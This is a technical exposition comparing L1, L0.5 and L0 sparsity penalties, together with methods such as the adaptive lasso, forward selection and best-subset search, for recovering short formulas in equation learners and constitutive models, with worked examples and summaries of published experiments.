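Refitting can also repair the formula, but only if L1 has kept all the true terms. In the middle column of the table, the formula at α = 1 still contains both true terms. Refitting gives coefficients of 2, 3 and nearly 0, so the false term is easy to spot and delete. At α = 2, L1 has deleted the true term x₁, and refitting gives 1.4x₂ + 2.4x₃. This formula accounts for 94 per cent of the variance of the noise-free signal, even though one of its two terms is false and a true one is missing.

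It is therefore safer to begin with a weak L1 penalty, accept a formula that is too long, and shorten it after removing the shrinkage. With enough data, a suitably weak penalty keeps all the true terms, though it may also keep false ones. Zhao and Yu discuss a procedure of this kind that Osborne and colleagues proposed in 1998, which uses L1 to make a first selection and then searches through subsets of the remaining terms to make the final one. The procedure consistently found the right model in their simulations.

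### Three phases of training an equation learner

Refitting can also be part of a single training run. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) uses the following schedule for an equation learner that can also divide. The schedule extends Martius and Lampert's approach and lasts 10,000 passes through the data for a network with one hidden layer.

1. For the first 2,500 passes there is no penalty, and the weights move freely.
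2. For the next 7,000 passes the L1 penalty is on, and many weights approach zero.
3. For the last 500 passes the penalty is off again. Weights smaller than 0.001 stay at exactly zero, and the others move to the values that fit best.

The first phase exists because weights sometimes got stuck at zero when the penalty was on from the beginning. A weight that starts negative and should end up positive has to pass through zero, and early in training the rest of the network may still be too inaccurate to move it past that point. The trap at u = v = 0 is an extreme case of the same problem.

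The third phase removes the shrinkage. It also freezes the small weights, so their slight fluctuations around zero no longer matter. For this reason, Sahoo and colleagues found that they did not need a special method for the L1 penalty. They describe this phase as holding the L0 count fixed, but the terms are still the ones that L1 chose. A true term whose weight is below 0.001 when the phase begins cannot come back, and a false term above that value can leave only if its weight fits best at zero. The schedule also does not prevent training from settling in a local minimum of the fitting error, so Sahoo and colleagues trained each network ten times from random starting weights.

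### The adaptive lasso

Zou's adaptive lasso changes the penalty instead of correcting its results afterwards. It first estimates every coefficient, for example by ordinary least squares, and then runs L1 with a separate penalty strength for each term. That strength is α divided by the size of the term's first estimate, or by some positive power of it, so terms with larger first estimates get a lighter penalty.

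Suppose the L1 penalty on a coefficient is divided by the size of its first estimate, z. If z is positive and the coefficient is kept, its new value is z − α/(2z). The removal threshold is √(α/2), so α = 2 gives a threshold of 1, as it does with the plain L1 penalty. At that setting, a coefficient of 3 shrinks to 2.67 instead of 2, and a coefficient of 10 shrinks to 9.9 instead of 9. Dividing the penalty by z² keeps the threshold at 1 and shrinks the coefficient of 3 only to 2.89.

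This also helps with the false term x₃. Suppose the first fit gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ coefficients of 2, 3 and 0.05. Their penalty strengths are then α/2, α/3 and 20α. The two true terms shrink much less, so they leave less error for x₃ to reduce. Adding x₃ would reduce the fitting error at a rate of about 0.56α but raise the penalty at a rate of 20α, so x₃ stays out.

Zou proved that, with suitably chosen penalty strengths, the adaptive lasso has two properties as the amount of data grows. The probability that it selects the right terms approaches 1, and it estimates their coefficients as accurately as if the right terms were known beforehand. It no longer needs the irrepresentable condition. Because the individual strengths are fixed before the second fit, the problem remains convex for a linear model.

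The proof assumes that the first estimate approaches the true coefficients as the data grow, and that there is a fixed number of terms, none of which is an exact combination of the others. With a realistic amount of data, nearly interchangeable terms can make the first estimate very poor. In the earlier example, where least squares gave 11 and −9 for two coefficients that should sum to 2, the adaptive lasso would penalize both terms only lightly. A ridge fit would be steadier, but it would give the two terms similar coefficients, which would hardly help to choose between them.

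Zou's results cover linear and generalised linear models. In a network with exponentials, the first estimate can be a local minimum that depends on the starting weights. A weight first estimated as exactly zero stays at zero, because the adaptive lasso divides the penalty by that estimate, which makes the penalty infinite. The unpenalised Mooney–Rivlin fit to brain tissue had w₁ = 0, so an adaptive lasso based on it would exclude that term at every penalty strength.

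## Why the L0.5 penalty biases less and has many local minima

With p = 0.5, the sum to minimise is (w − z)² + α√|w|. For positive w, the slope of the penalty is α/(2√w), which approaches infinity as w approaches zero and shrinks as w grows. With α = 1, the slope is 5 at w = 0.01, 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.05 at w = 100, whereas the slope of L1 is 1 at all three. L0.5 therefore pushes small coefficients strongly towards zero but barely shrinks large ones.

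For positive z, setting the slope of the whole sum to zero gives

w + α/(4√w) = z

The left-hand side has a minimum of 0.75α^(2/3), at w = 0.25α^(2/3). If z is below this minimum, the equation has no solution and the sum increases steadily from w = 0, so the penalty removes the term. If z is above it, there are two solutions: the smaller is a local maximum of the sum and the larger is a local minimum.

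The valley is lower than the point w = 0 only if z exceeds the removal threshold. At the threshold the two are level, so (w − z)² + α√w = z². Combining this with the slope equation gives w = (α/2)^(2/3) and z = 1.5w, so

T = 1.5(α/2)^(2/3) ≈ 0.945α^(2/3)

As z passes T, the best w jumps from 0 to ⅔T. Under L1 it would grow continuously from zero.

The slope equation is a cubic in √w, so it has an exact solution. Xu and colleagues (2012), in *L1/2 regularization*, used it to derive the half-thresholding rule (here "L1/2" does mean L0.5). In the form given by a follow-up paper, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *L1/2 Regularization*, the rule sets w to zero if |z| is at most T, and otherwise to

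w = ⅔z · [1 + cos(2π/3 − ⅔φ)], where φ = arccos[(α/8) · (|z|/3)^(−3/2)]

A threshold of 1 takes α ≈ 1.09. A coefficient of 3 then comes out as 2.84.

| Unpenalised coefficient z | Under L1, T = 1 | Under L0.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.84 |
| 30 | 29 | 29.95 |

For large z, the shrinkage is about α/(4√z), so it falls as the coefficient grows. This makes the trade-off less severe than with L1. In the earlier example of one true term and ten false ones, the lowest sum of squared coefficient errors with L1 was 0.63. L0.5 with a threshold of 1 removes all ten false terms and reduces the sum to 0.03.

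### Two local minima for every sizeable term

The infinite slope at zero also makes w = 0 a local minimum however large z is, so optimization can get stuck there. As w approaches zero, √w shrinks more slowly than w, so a small enough move away from zero always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the fitting error. With z = 3 and α = 1.09 again, moving w from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.034 to the penalty and takes only 0.006 off the fitting error. The total rises until w = 0.008, then falls from about 9 to 1.86 at the other local minimum.

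A term has this second minimum once z exceeds 0.75α^(2/3), which is about 0.79T. If the terms are independent, the objective is a sum of separate one-coefficient problems, so every combination of their minima is a local minimum. Eight terms above that size therefore give 2⁸ = 256 local minima, one for each subset of the terms, whereas an L1 penalty on the same terms gives only one minimum.

Correlation between terms changes the number of local minima. *Complexity of Unconstrained L2-Lp Minimization* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an example much like the two interchangeable terms in simple shear, with a fitting error of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². With α = 1, the local minima are at (0.70, 0), (0, 0.70) and (0, 0), and none of them has both terms present.

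Chen and colleagues also proved that finding the lowest minimum is NP-hard whenever 0 ≤ p < 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows polynomially with their size. One of their proofs uses the puzzle of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets two coefficients, one per group, and the fitting error pulls their sum towards 1. Since a penalty with p below 1 is smallest when one of the two is zero, the best solution puts each number in a single group. Another part of the error grows with the difference between the two group sums. The total reaches a known lower bound only if an equal split exists, so a method that always found the lowest minimum would also solve the puzzle.

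This result matters less for short lists of terms, because a computer can fit all 256 subsets of an eight-term network, at least when the model is linear in its coefficients. Chen and colleagues suggest trying every combination when the target is a formula of one to three terms.

A strong enough penalty also provably limits the number of terms at every local minimum that is no worse than the all-zero formula. Training can therefore stop at the wrong minimum and still return a short formula, so a short formula is not evidence that training found the right terms.

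### Where training starts

The optimization is easier in one respect than the number of minima suggests, because few random starts lead to zero. If w starts at a random value between 0 and 1, z is 1.2 and T is 1, small downhill steps take w to zero only if it starts below 0.057. For z = 3, it must start below 0.008. With eight independent terms of size 1.2, all eight would stay nonzero in about 63 per cent of runs.

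The sign of the starting value matters far more, because a weight that has to change sign gets stuck at zero. If the starting signs are random, all eight terms start with the correct sign in only one run out of 256. Equation learners have this problem, but constitutive networks with non-negative coefficients avoid it.

### The smoothed version in equation learners

Real training steps are not infinitely small, and the infinite slope makes them erratic. At w = 0.0001 and α = 1.09, the penalty's slope is 54, so a step size of 0.01 throws the weight 0.54 to the other side of zero. Kim and colleagues therefore used a smoothed penalty, which Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data*, credit to Wu and colleagues (2014). It equals √|w| when |w| is at least a, and otherwise

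√(−w⁴/(8a³) + 3w²/(4a) + 3a/8)

The two pieces have the same value and slope at |w| = a. Kim and colleagues set a = 0.01, which limits the slope to about 5.3 times α.

The smoothed penalty has zero slope at w = 0, like L2, so it no longer produces exact zeros. With α = 1.09, a term with z = 0.5 should vanish, but its coefficient settles at about 0.0008 and has to be removed with a cut-off. The cut-off is easy to choose at this strength because the smoothed penalty, unlike L1, leaves a gap between suppressed coefficients, which end up below 0.01, and surviving ones, which are at least 0.25α^(2/3), or 0.26.

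Smoothing also removes some of the local minima. With α = 1.09, the penalty's slope never exceeds 5.7, so a term with z above about 2.9 can no longer get stuck near zero. At the weaker strength Kim and colleagues used, 0.005, an independent term on this scale has only one minimum, whatever its size. But smoothing does not make the problem easy in general, since Chen and colleagues proved that it is still NP-hard with a different smoothed penalty, (|w| + ε)^p.

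### The experiments of Kim and colleagues

In 2019, Kim and colleagues tested the smoothed penalty on ten formulas that their equation learner could represent. Each hidden layer contained constants, identities, squares, sines, exponentials, S-shaped curves and products, with two to four copies of each. The extra copies made training less sensitive to the starting weights. The inputs lay between −1 and 1.

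Kim and colleagues trained each network for 2,000 steps with the penalty. They then fixed the small weights at zero and trained the others for 10,000 steps without a penalty, much like the end of the three-phase L1 schedule. They did 20 runs for each formula, starting from random weights, and counted a run as correct if it found the right formula, even with small extra terms or slight errors in the coefficients. They repeated the test with a relaxed L0 penalty, which trains a random on-off gate for each weight.

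| Formula | Correct runs out of 20, smoothed L0.5 | Correct runs out of 20, relaxed L0 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 20 |
| x² | 12 | 15 |
| x³ | 6 | 1 |
| sin(2πx) | 9 | 17 |
| xy | 16 | 20 |
| 1/(1 + e^(−10x)) | 6 | 11 |
| xy/2 + z/2 | 1 | 19 |
| exp(−x²) | 1 | 3 |
| x² + sin(2πy) | 4 | 16 |
| x² + y − 2z | 12 | 18 |

L0.5 succeeded in 87 of 200 runs and relaxed L0 in 140. Relaxed L0 did better on eight formulas and worse only on x³. Most of the L0.5 failures probably came from the network rather than the penalty, since a penalty strength of 0.005 creates hardly any local minima for a single term. Kim and colleagues also blamed the local minima of the equation learner itself.

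Their evidence against L1 is much weaker. They report that L0.5 gave "much simpler expressions" than L1, and that L0.3 and L0.7 brought no significant overall improvement over L0.5, but they give no success counts for L1, L0.3 or L0.7. The experiments therefore do not show whether L0.5 finds the right formula more often than L1, or by how much.

With 10 per cent noise the network could still find the correct answer, and with a third hidden layer it found (x₁ + x₂x₃)³. Kim and colleagues also attached the equation learner to an image-recognition network and trained the two together to add two handwritten digits. All the training sums were below 15. On larger sums, with images not used in training, the combined network was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when an ordinary network replaced the equation learner.

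Another experiment shows how a cut-off can remove the wrong term. The network had to predict the next velocity of a weight on a spring from its position u, its velocity v and a number z that a second network had extracted from the motion. The learned formula ended with 0.0037vz + 0.0133z². The vz term is a second-order correction with a theoretical coefficient of 0.0046, but the z² term should not be there. A cut-off of 0.01 on these coefficients would delete the vz term and keep the z² term.

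### Later equation learners

Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon (2021), in *Symbolic regression for scientific discovery*, used the smoothed penalty to forecast wind speed in three Danish cities from 80 inputs. They searched for the best penalty strength and a for each city, and settled on strengths of 3 to 5, values of a from 0.0005 to 0.005, and cut-offs of about 0.008. The cut-offs removed 98 per cent of the weights, and the formulas used at most six of the inputs. They credit Kim and colleagues with showing that L0.5 gives simpler expressions than both L0 and L1, but Kim and colleagues claimed this only about L1, and L0 did better in their success counts.

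Li and colleagues added a second network that chooses the number of layers and the functions in each. They kept the smoothed penalty and set weights below 0.01 to zero after training. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) still uses this recipe, again setting a = 0.01 and training for 20,000 steps with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

Other designs replace the fixed cut-off or drop L0.5. *SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) gives every weight its own trainable threshold. A weight below its threshold counts as zero but continues to train, so it can return. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes training without a sparsity penalty. Its method repeatedly deletes the connections that contribute least to the next layer and retrains the rest. It measures a connection's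 contribution as the weight times the average signal it carries.

Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, went back to L1 and combined it with a penalty that removes whole units. They trained without either penalty for the first 200 steps, then used a second-order method with a proximal step. Some small weights remained that might not matter, so they pruned at several cut-offs, refitted each version and compared the results. At the three lower noise levels, their network fitted 96 to 97 per cent of the known-formula problems in a standard benchmark almost perfectly. This result doesn't show which penalty is better, because it measures only accuracy and the network's units also differ from those of earlier equation learners.

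Researchers use 0.5 rather than another power below 1 partly for convenience, because most other powers have no simple thresholding formula. *GoPrune* (Xu and Xiu, 2025) compared powers of 0, ½ and ⅔ for removing channels from image-recognition networks. Across six networks and two data sets, ⅔ gave the best accuracy in eight cases, 0 in three and ½ in one. Those networks contain no named terms, so the result is only weak evidence for choosing a penalty for formulas, but it doesn't support 0.5 as the best choice in general.

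### Ways around the local minima

The simplest remedy for local minima is to train many times from different starting weights and keep the best result. Kim and colleagues argue that one correct run is enough, because the right formula can be recognised: it is usually simpler and far more accurate outside the training range. That works if data from outside the range are available, but it takes many runs when success is rare. If 5 per cent of runs succeed, 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance of including a correct one, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 59 runs.

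A convex fitting error has no poor local minima when α = 0, so raising α gradually from 0 lets the coefficients first settle at their unpenalised values, with the right signs. As α grows, each coefficient follows its own nonzero local minimum until that minimum disappears. For independent terms, the result is nearly optimal. The only mistakes are terms with z between 0.79T and T, which stay in the model although removing them would lower the total loss. This isn't guaranteed for correlated terms, because the unpenalised fit may be a poor starting point.

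Reweighted L1 replaces the square-root curve with its tangent at the current coefficient w₀. This gives an L1 problem in which each term has its own penalty strength, α/(2√w₀). Solving it gives new coefficients, which set the strengths for the next round. The method works much like an adaptive lasso that updates its first estimate after every round. With α = 1.09 and a start at the unpenalised values, a coefficient of 3 reaches 2.84 in two rounds, while one of 0.5 falls to 0.12 and then to zero. A coefficient of 0.9 settles at 0.52, although zero would give a lower total, so the method can still end in a local minimum. As with the adaptive lasso, a term that reaches zero stays there. Adding a small constant to w₀ in the strength formula lets it become nonzero again.

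Half thresholding can serve as a proximal step, as soft thresholding does for L1, and it gives exact zeros without smoothing. Zeng and colleagues proved that the procedure converges for linear models if the steps are small enough. It converges to a local minimum if the penalty is weak enough relative to the smallest nonzero coefficient.

The step size determines whether such a procedure can leave the trap at zero. Suppose w = 0, z = 3 and T = 1. A step that covers the whole distance takes w to 3, and half thresholding lowers it to 2.84, so the term stays away from zero. A step that covers 1 per cent of the distance takes w to only 0.03. The threshold for a step of that size is 0.046, so the term returns to zero. Neural networks usually need small steps, so the procedure helps them less.

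### Penalties that go flat

SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation; Fan and Li, 2001) and MCP (minimax concave penalty; Zhang, 2010) remove the bias on large coefficients without an infinite slope at zero. Both start with the slope of L1 and become flat for large coefficients, which then keep their unpenalised values.

SCAD keeps the full L1 slope until the coefficient reaches T and usually becomes flat at 3.7T. MCP's slope starts to fall immediately and reaches zero at a size the user chooses. With T = 1 and MCP flat from 3 onwards, SCAD shrinks a coefficient of 3 to 2.59, while MCP leaves it unchanged. A coefficient of 1.2 becomes 0.2 under SCAD, 0.3 under MCP and 0.92 under L0.5.

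At these settings, each single-coefficient problem has only one minimum, because the slope of the penalty falls more slowly than the slope of the fitting error rises. With independent terms, SCAD and MCP therefore avoid the 256 minima of L0.5, but they shrink coefficients just above the threshold more than L0.5 does. Strongly correlated terms can still produce local minima, because they make the fitting error almost flat in some directions.

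### When noise favours L1

Less shrinkage helps only if the surviving terms are real. Suppose noise alone gives a false term an unpenalised coefficient of 1.1, just above a threshold of 1. L1 shrinks it to 0.1, which does little harm, but L0.5 shrinks it only to 0.79.

*Does ℓp-minimization outperform ℓ1-minimization?* (Zheng, Maleki and colleagues, 2015) compares powers from 0 to 1 in linear models with random, independent inputs and fewer measurements than candidate terms. It uses the best penalty strength for each power and measures the squared error of the coefficients. Its comparison of the lowest minima relies partly on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is widely accepted but not fully rigorous.

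Without noise, the lowest minimum for any p below 1 exactly recovers the true coefficients if there are more measurements than true terms. L1 needs more measurements. With a little noise, smaller powers do better and p = 0 does best. When noise is large, L1 beats every power below 1, even if the other methods start from the best possible point. In one calculation, with 1 per cent of the coefficients non-zero, L1 was already ahead at moderate noise.

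Together with the earlier theorem of Wang, Weng and Maleki, which covered powers of 1 and above, this result suggests that the best power rises with the noise, from near 0 for very clean data, through 1, to 2 for very noisy data. However, one result concerns the error of the coefficients and the other concerns the choice of terms after a cut-off. Careful material tests are closer to the clean end, which favours L0.5, but their terms are strongly correlated, and neither theory accounts for that.

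The advantage at low noise also depends on reaching a good minimum. Zheng and colleagues found that, from a bad start and with the least favourable true coefficients, penalties with a small power p did much worse than L1, and those with p above 0.9 did only slightly better. In their simulations, starting all coefficients at zero led to the worst of the possible end points. One remedy is to solve the L1 problem first, then lower p in steps, starting each time from the previous solution. With the least favourable coefficients, this did no better than the best single power, which was only slightly better than L1. When the true coefficients followed a bell curve, a more typical case, a power of 0.75 recovered formulas with many more terms than L1 could. Lowering p in steps finds a suitable power even when it isn't known in advance.

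## Counting terms with the L0 penalty

With p = 0, the sum to minimise is (w − z)², plus α if w is not zero. Setting w to zero avoids the penalty but leaves a fitting error of z². Every other value of w costs α, whatever its size, so the best of them is w = z, which has no fitting error and a total of α. Comparing the two totals gives the rule:

- If z² is at most α, then w = 0.
- If z² is larger than α, then w = z.

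Statisticians call this hard thresholding. L0 removes coefficients whose magnitude is below T = √α and leaves the rest at their unpenalised values, so it has no shrinkage bias. With a threshold of 1, a coefficient of 1.2 stays at 1.2, whereas L0.5 reduces it to 0.92 and L1 to 0.2. In the earlier example of one true term and ten false ones, L0 with this threshold removes all the false terms and leaves the true coefficient at its correct value of 3.

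The false term x₃ that L1 could not keep out is no problem for L0 either. The true formula there was 2x₁ + 3x₂, and x₃ was mostly a mixture of x₁ and x₂. With unlimited data, and leaving out the noise that no formula can fit, the best formulas of each size have these errors:

| Terms | Best formula | Fitting error | Error plus L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 3.33x₃ | 1.89 | 1.89 + α |
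| 2 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | 0 | 2α |

Any positive α below 1.89 selects the true formula, because adding x₃ to it would increase the penalty by α without improving the fit. Between 1.89 and 11.1, L0 selects x₃ alone. So a penalty that is too strong can still select a false term, but a wide range of strengths works, whereas none did under L1.

### The same α means different things

Turning the three threshold formulas around gives the penalty strength that each penalty needs for a given removal threshold.

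| Threshold T | L1: α = 2T | L0.5: α ≈ 1.09T^1.5 | L0: α = T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 34 | 100 |

At a threshold of 0.1, L1 needs a penalty strength α 20 times that of L0. At a threshold of 10, L0 needs the larger α. The order reverses because α has different units under each penalty. If the coefficients are in kilopascals, α is in kilopascals for L1 but in kilopascals squared for L0. Rewriting a threshold of 0.1 kilopascals as 100 pascals changes α from 0.2 to 200 for L1, from 0.034 to 1,089 for L0.5, and from 0.01 to 10,000 for L0, although the data and the selected terms stay the same.

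Comparing the formulas that the penalties produce at one value of α is therefore misleading. At α = 0.01, L1 removes coefficients up to 0.005, L0.5 up to 0.044 and L0 up to 0.1, so L0 would look like the most aggressive penalty only because α has different units in each penalty. Matching the thresholds solves this for uncorrelated terms on the same scale. For correlated terms, a fairer method is to adjust each α until the formulas have the same number of terms, and then compare how well they fit.

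### Every subset is a local minimum

The L0 penalty is harder to minimise than the others. Suppose the model is linear in its coefficients and training has found the best fit for some subset of the terms. A small change to a nonzero coefficient leaves the count the same and cannot improve the fit. Moving an absent term's coefficient away from zero adds α to the total, but a small enough move reduces the fitting error by less than α. The best fit for every subset is therefore a local minimum.

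An eight-term network has 256 such minima, unless a coefficient in some subset's best fit happens to be zero. Small coefficients and correlated terms do not reduce this number, as they do under L0.5.

Sixteen terms have 65,536 subsets, and thirty-two have more than four billion. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) reports that most statisticians dismissed the problem as intractable and that the standard software could not handle more than about 30 candidate terms.

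### Penalising the count and limiting it

We can get a short formula either by adding a penalty α to the fitting error for each term, or by setting a maximum number of terms k and finding the best fit within it. For L2 and L1, the two approaches are equivalent if the fitting error is convex. McCulloch and colleagues treat them as equivalent for every power p, but Bertsimas and colleagues point out that they are not equivalent for L0.

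Suppose the best formulas with one, two and three terms have fitting errors of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Terms | Fitting error | Total at α = 0.05 | Total at α = 0.4 | Total at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The two-term formula beats the one-term formula only if α is below 0.1, and it beats the three-term formula only if α is above 0.7. No α satisfies both conditions, so as α increases, the selection jumps from three terms to one at α = 0.4. This happens when the second term barely reduces the error without the third.

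Someone who wants the best two-term formula must therefore limit the number of terms directly, with k = 2. A limit can select every formula that the penalty can, because any formula the penalty selects is also the best one of its size. Most of the search methods below work with the number of terms and do not need α.

### Trying every small formula

The simplest reliable method is to fit every formula up to a certain size. A library of eight terms gives 8 formulas with one term, 28 with two and 56 with three, so finding the best formula of each size takes only 92 fits. Formulas of the same size have the same L0 penalty, so the best one is the one with the lowest fitting error.

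Linka and Kuhl (2024), in *Best-in-class modeling*, did this for all one-term and two-term formulas on seven data sets. The formulas for rubber, for an artificial meat made from tofu and wheat protein, and for the grey and white matter of the human brain drew on the eight candidate terms from I₁ and I₂. Pig skin and two layers of a human artery have fibres that make them stiffer in one direction, so their formulas could also use eight terms built from I₄ and I₅, two measures of deformation along the fibres. This made 552 formulas in total.

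For rubber, the best single term was the neo-Hookean law, w₁(I₁ − 3), and the best pair added an exponential of I₁ − 3. The textbook Mooney–Rivlin law ranked only fourth among the pairs. For the artificial meat, the best two-term fits had one coefficient equal to zero, so adding a second term did not improve the fit.

An exhaustive search also shows how close the runners-up are. A single training run with a penalty returns only one formula, even if another might fit almost as well. For the artificial meat, an exponential of I₂ − 3 ranked first, closely followed by the same exponential of I₁ − 3, with nearly identical coefficients (15.661 and 15.656 kilopascals). Such a close result is a reason for caution when reading a physical mechanism into the winning term.

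The number of fits grows quickly with the number of terms allowed in the formula. With sixteen candidate terms, trying every formula of up to three terms requires 696 fits, and trying every formula of up to five requires 6,884. If the terms contain trainable exponents, each fit can have local minima, though a fit with two or three terms is much easier to repeat from several starting points than one with sixteen.

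### Adding one term at a time

Forward selection avoids most of this work. It fits each term alone and keeps the best one, then tries adding each remaining term, keeps the best addition, and repeats. Choosing three terms out of sixteen this way takes 16 + 15 + 14 = 45 fits.

This is how Linka and Kuhl describe best-in-class modelling in general, with the search stopping once the error is low enough. They prefer adding terms to a formula over removing them because the full sixteen-term fit is not unique when the terms contain exponentials. Different starting weights lead to different coefficients, so it is unclear which terms to remove.

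Forward selection can fail because the best single term need not belong to the best pair. In the example with x₃, x₃ alone leaves an error of 1.89, compared with 4 for x₂ and 9 for x₁, because it contains a share of both. Forward selection therefore starts with x₃ and then adds x₂, which gives 1.4x₂ + 2.4x₃ and an error of 0.8, although x₁ and x₂ together would fit perfectly. A term that combines parts of two mechanisms can be the best choice for a one-term formula and add nothing once each mechanism has its own term.

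The third step repairs the damage in this case, because adding x₁ and refitting reduces the coefficient of x₃ to zero.

The same thing happened with the pig skin. The best single term was (I₅ − 1)², but the best pair combined two exponentials, one built from I₁ and the other from I₄. Linka and Kuhl found this pair because they had fitted all 120 possible pairs. Strict forward selection would have kept the I₅ term and missed this pair.

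Orthogonal matching pursuit is a faster relative of forward selection for models that are linear in their coefficients. It works as follows:

1. Start with no terms, so that all the data are unexplained.
2. Find the term that correlates most strongly with the unexplained part of the data, and add it to the formula.
3. Refit all the chosen terms together by least squares, without a penalty.
4. Subtract the new prediction from the data to get the new unexplained part, and return to step 2.

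Forward selection refits the formula once for each candidate, whereas matching pursuit computes a correlation for each candidate and then refits once. Matching pursuit can make the same mistake as forward selection. In the example, the correlations with the noise-free data are 0.55 for x₁, 0.83 for x₂ and 0.92 for x₃, so it also starts with x₃.

### Removing terms from a full formula

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016, instead starts from the full formula. It repeats the same fit-and-delete loop as PDE-FIND, but with plain least squares rather than ridge regression.

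If the terms are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the first round is exactly hard thresholding. A cut-off of T then gives the same formula as an L0 penalty with α = T², and refitting changes nothing. SINDy also solves the x₃ example immediately, because the full fit gives coefficients of 2, 3 and 0.

Repeated removal does less well when terms are so similar that the full fit is unreliable. In the earlier example, least squares gave 11 and −9 for two coefficients that should sum to 2, and both terms would survive any reasonable cut-off. Forward selection would start with one of them, leaving little for the second to explain. Both methods tend to go wrong at the beginning, forward selection because the formula has too few terms to judge a candidate fairly, and removal because it has too many. McCulloch and colleagues add that repeated removal converges well when the fitting error is convex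 but has no such guarantee when it is not.

### Proving that a subset is the best

None of these shortcuts can prove that its answer is the best one. Bertsimas and colleagues showed that general-purpose optimisation software can often do so for linear models without trying every subset. They give each term a switch s, which must be 0 or 1, and require that

|w| ≤ M·s

where M is a number larger than any coefficient in the best formula. If a term's switch is 0, its coefficient must be zero. If the switch is 1, the coefficient is free up to size M. The switches may add up to at most k. Problems that mix ordinary variables with whole-number variables in this way are called mixed-integer problems, and solvers for them work roughly like this:

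1. Allow the switches to take fractions between 0 and 1. The problem is then convex and easy to solve. Its error is a lower bound, because the relaxed problem allows every genuine k-term formula and others besides.
2. Choose one switch and split the problem in two, with the switch at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other. Solve both halves with the remaining switches still relaxed.
3. Discard any half whose lower bound is above the error of a genuine k-term formula that the solver has already found. None of the subsets in it can win.
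4. Keep splitting what is left until the lowest remaining bound meets the best formula found.

The solver's first step is closely related to L1. If the switches can be fractions that add up to k, the coefficients' absolute values can add up to at most Mk, which is an L1 limit. The lasso solves a looser version of this starting problem.

Starting with a good formula lets the solver discard more subsets early. To find one, Bertsimas and colleagues take a gradient step on the fitting error, keep the k largest coefficients, set the others to zero, and repeat until the coefficients converge. They then refit the remaining coefficients, and they run the procedure from fifty random starting points.

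On medical data with 64 candidate terms, this procedure took about a second to find a nine-term formula, but the formula's error was 13 per cent above that of the best one found. Starting from the procedure's formula, the solver reached the best one in just under six minutes. Without that start, the solver's error was still 0.4 per cent above the best after more than eight minutes. For formulas of six or seven terms, the solver found the best one within seconds but took another 10 to 20 minutes to prove that no other was better. The 64 candidates have about 75 million subsets of six terms.

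In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) report one run that found the best eight of 100 terms, out of 186 billion possible combinations, in about three minutes. Most problems of that size took an hour or more. The lasso computed solutions for 100 penalty strengths in less than a hundredth of a second.

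Constitutive networks with eight terms do not need this method, but libraries with dozens of terms might. The terms would need fixed exponents, because trainable numbers inside the exponentials make the relaxed problem nonconvex, and a solver that stops at a local minimum then no longer gives a valid lower bound.

### Unstable choices and noisy data

Even with a perfect search, a small change in the data can change the fitted model abruptly, because L0 either keeps a coefficient in full or deletes it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and repeating an experiment moves an unpenalised coefficient from 0.99 to 1.01. Under L0 the fitted coefficient jumps from 0 to 1.01, while under L1 it moves from 0 to 0.01. When two terms are nearly interchangeable, a similar change in the data can replace one with the other. McCulloch and colleagues list this instability among the main disadvantages of L0.

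L1 is more stable than L0, but it is not algorithmically stable either. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that sparsity and algorithmic stability contradict each other, so the lasso cannot be stable in that sense. At a fixed penalty strength, the lasso's predictions do change continuously with the data, as Hastie and colleagues explain, whereas the predictions of the best subset can jump.

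Searching through many subsets also fits some of the noise. When a computer chooses the best of 28 pairs of terms, the choice of pair can fit noise, in addition to the two coefficients, which could do so even if the pair were chosen before seeing the data. False terms selected this way do more harm under L0 and L0.5 than under L1, which shrinks them.

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. Bertsimas and colleagues found in their simulations that the best subset generally predicted better than the lasso. Hastie and colleagues objected that the data in those simulations were unusually clean. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise, was about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 6, a perfect formula explains 86 per cent of the variance in the data, which Hastie and colleagues call unheard of for noisy observational data. They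 consider 20 per cent more typical, which a perfect formula would explain at a ratio of 0.25.

They repeated the comparison with ratios from 0.05 to 6, tuning each method to predict well on separate data. The lasso predicted better at low ratios and the best subset at high ones. In one set of simulations with moderately correlated terms, the best subset overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.2 with 10 candidate terms and 100 samples, and at about 0.4 with 100 candidates and 500 samples. Stronger correlation usually raised that ratio. With 1,000 candidates and at most 100 samples, the best subset often didn't overtake the lasso at any ratio, but the solver had only three minutes for each formula size and may not have found the best subset.

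In these simulations, forward selection predicted about as well as the best subset in all the settings, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A relaxed lasso did best overall. It selects terms with L1 and then sets each coefficient somewhere between its L1 value and its refitted value. It predicted as well as the lasso in noisy data and as well as the best subset in clean data. Its formulas in clean data were also as short as those of the best subset, while the plain lasso kept many more terms.

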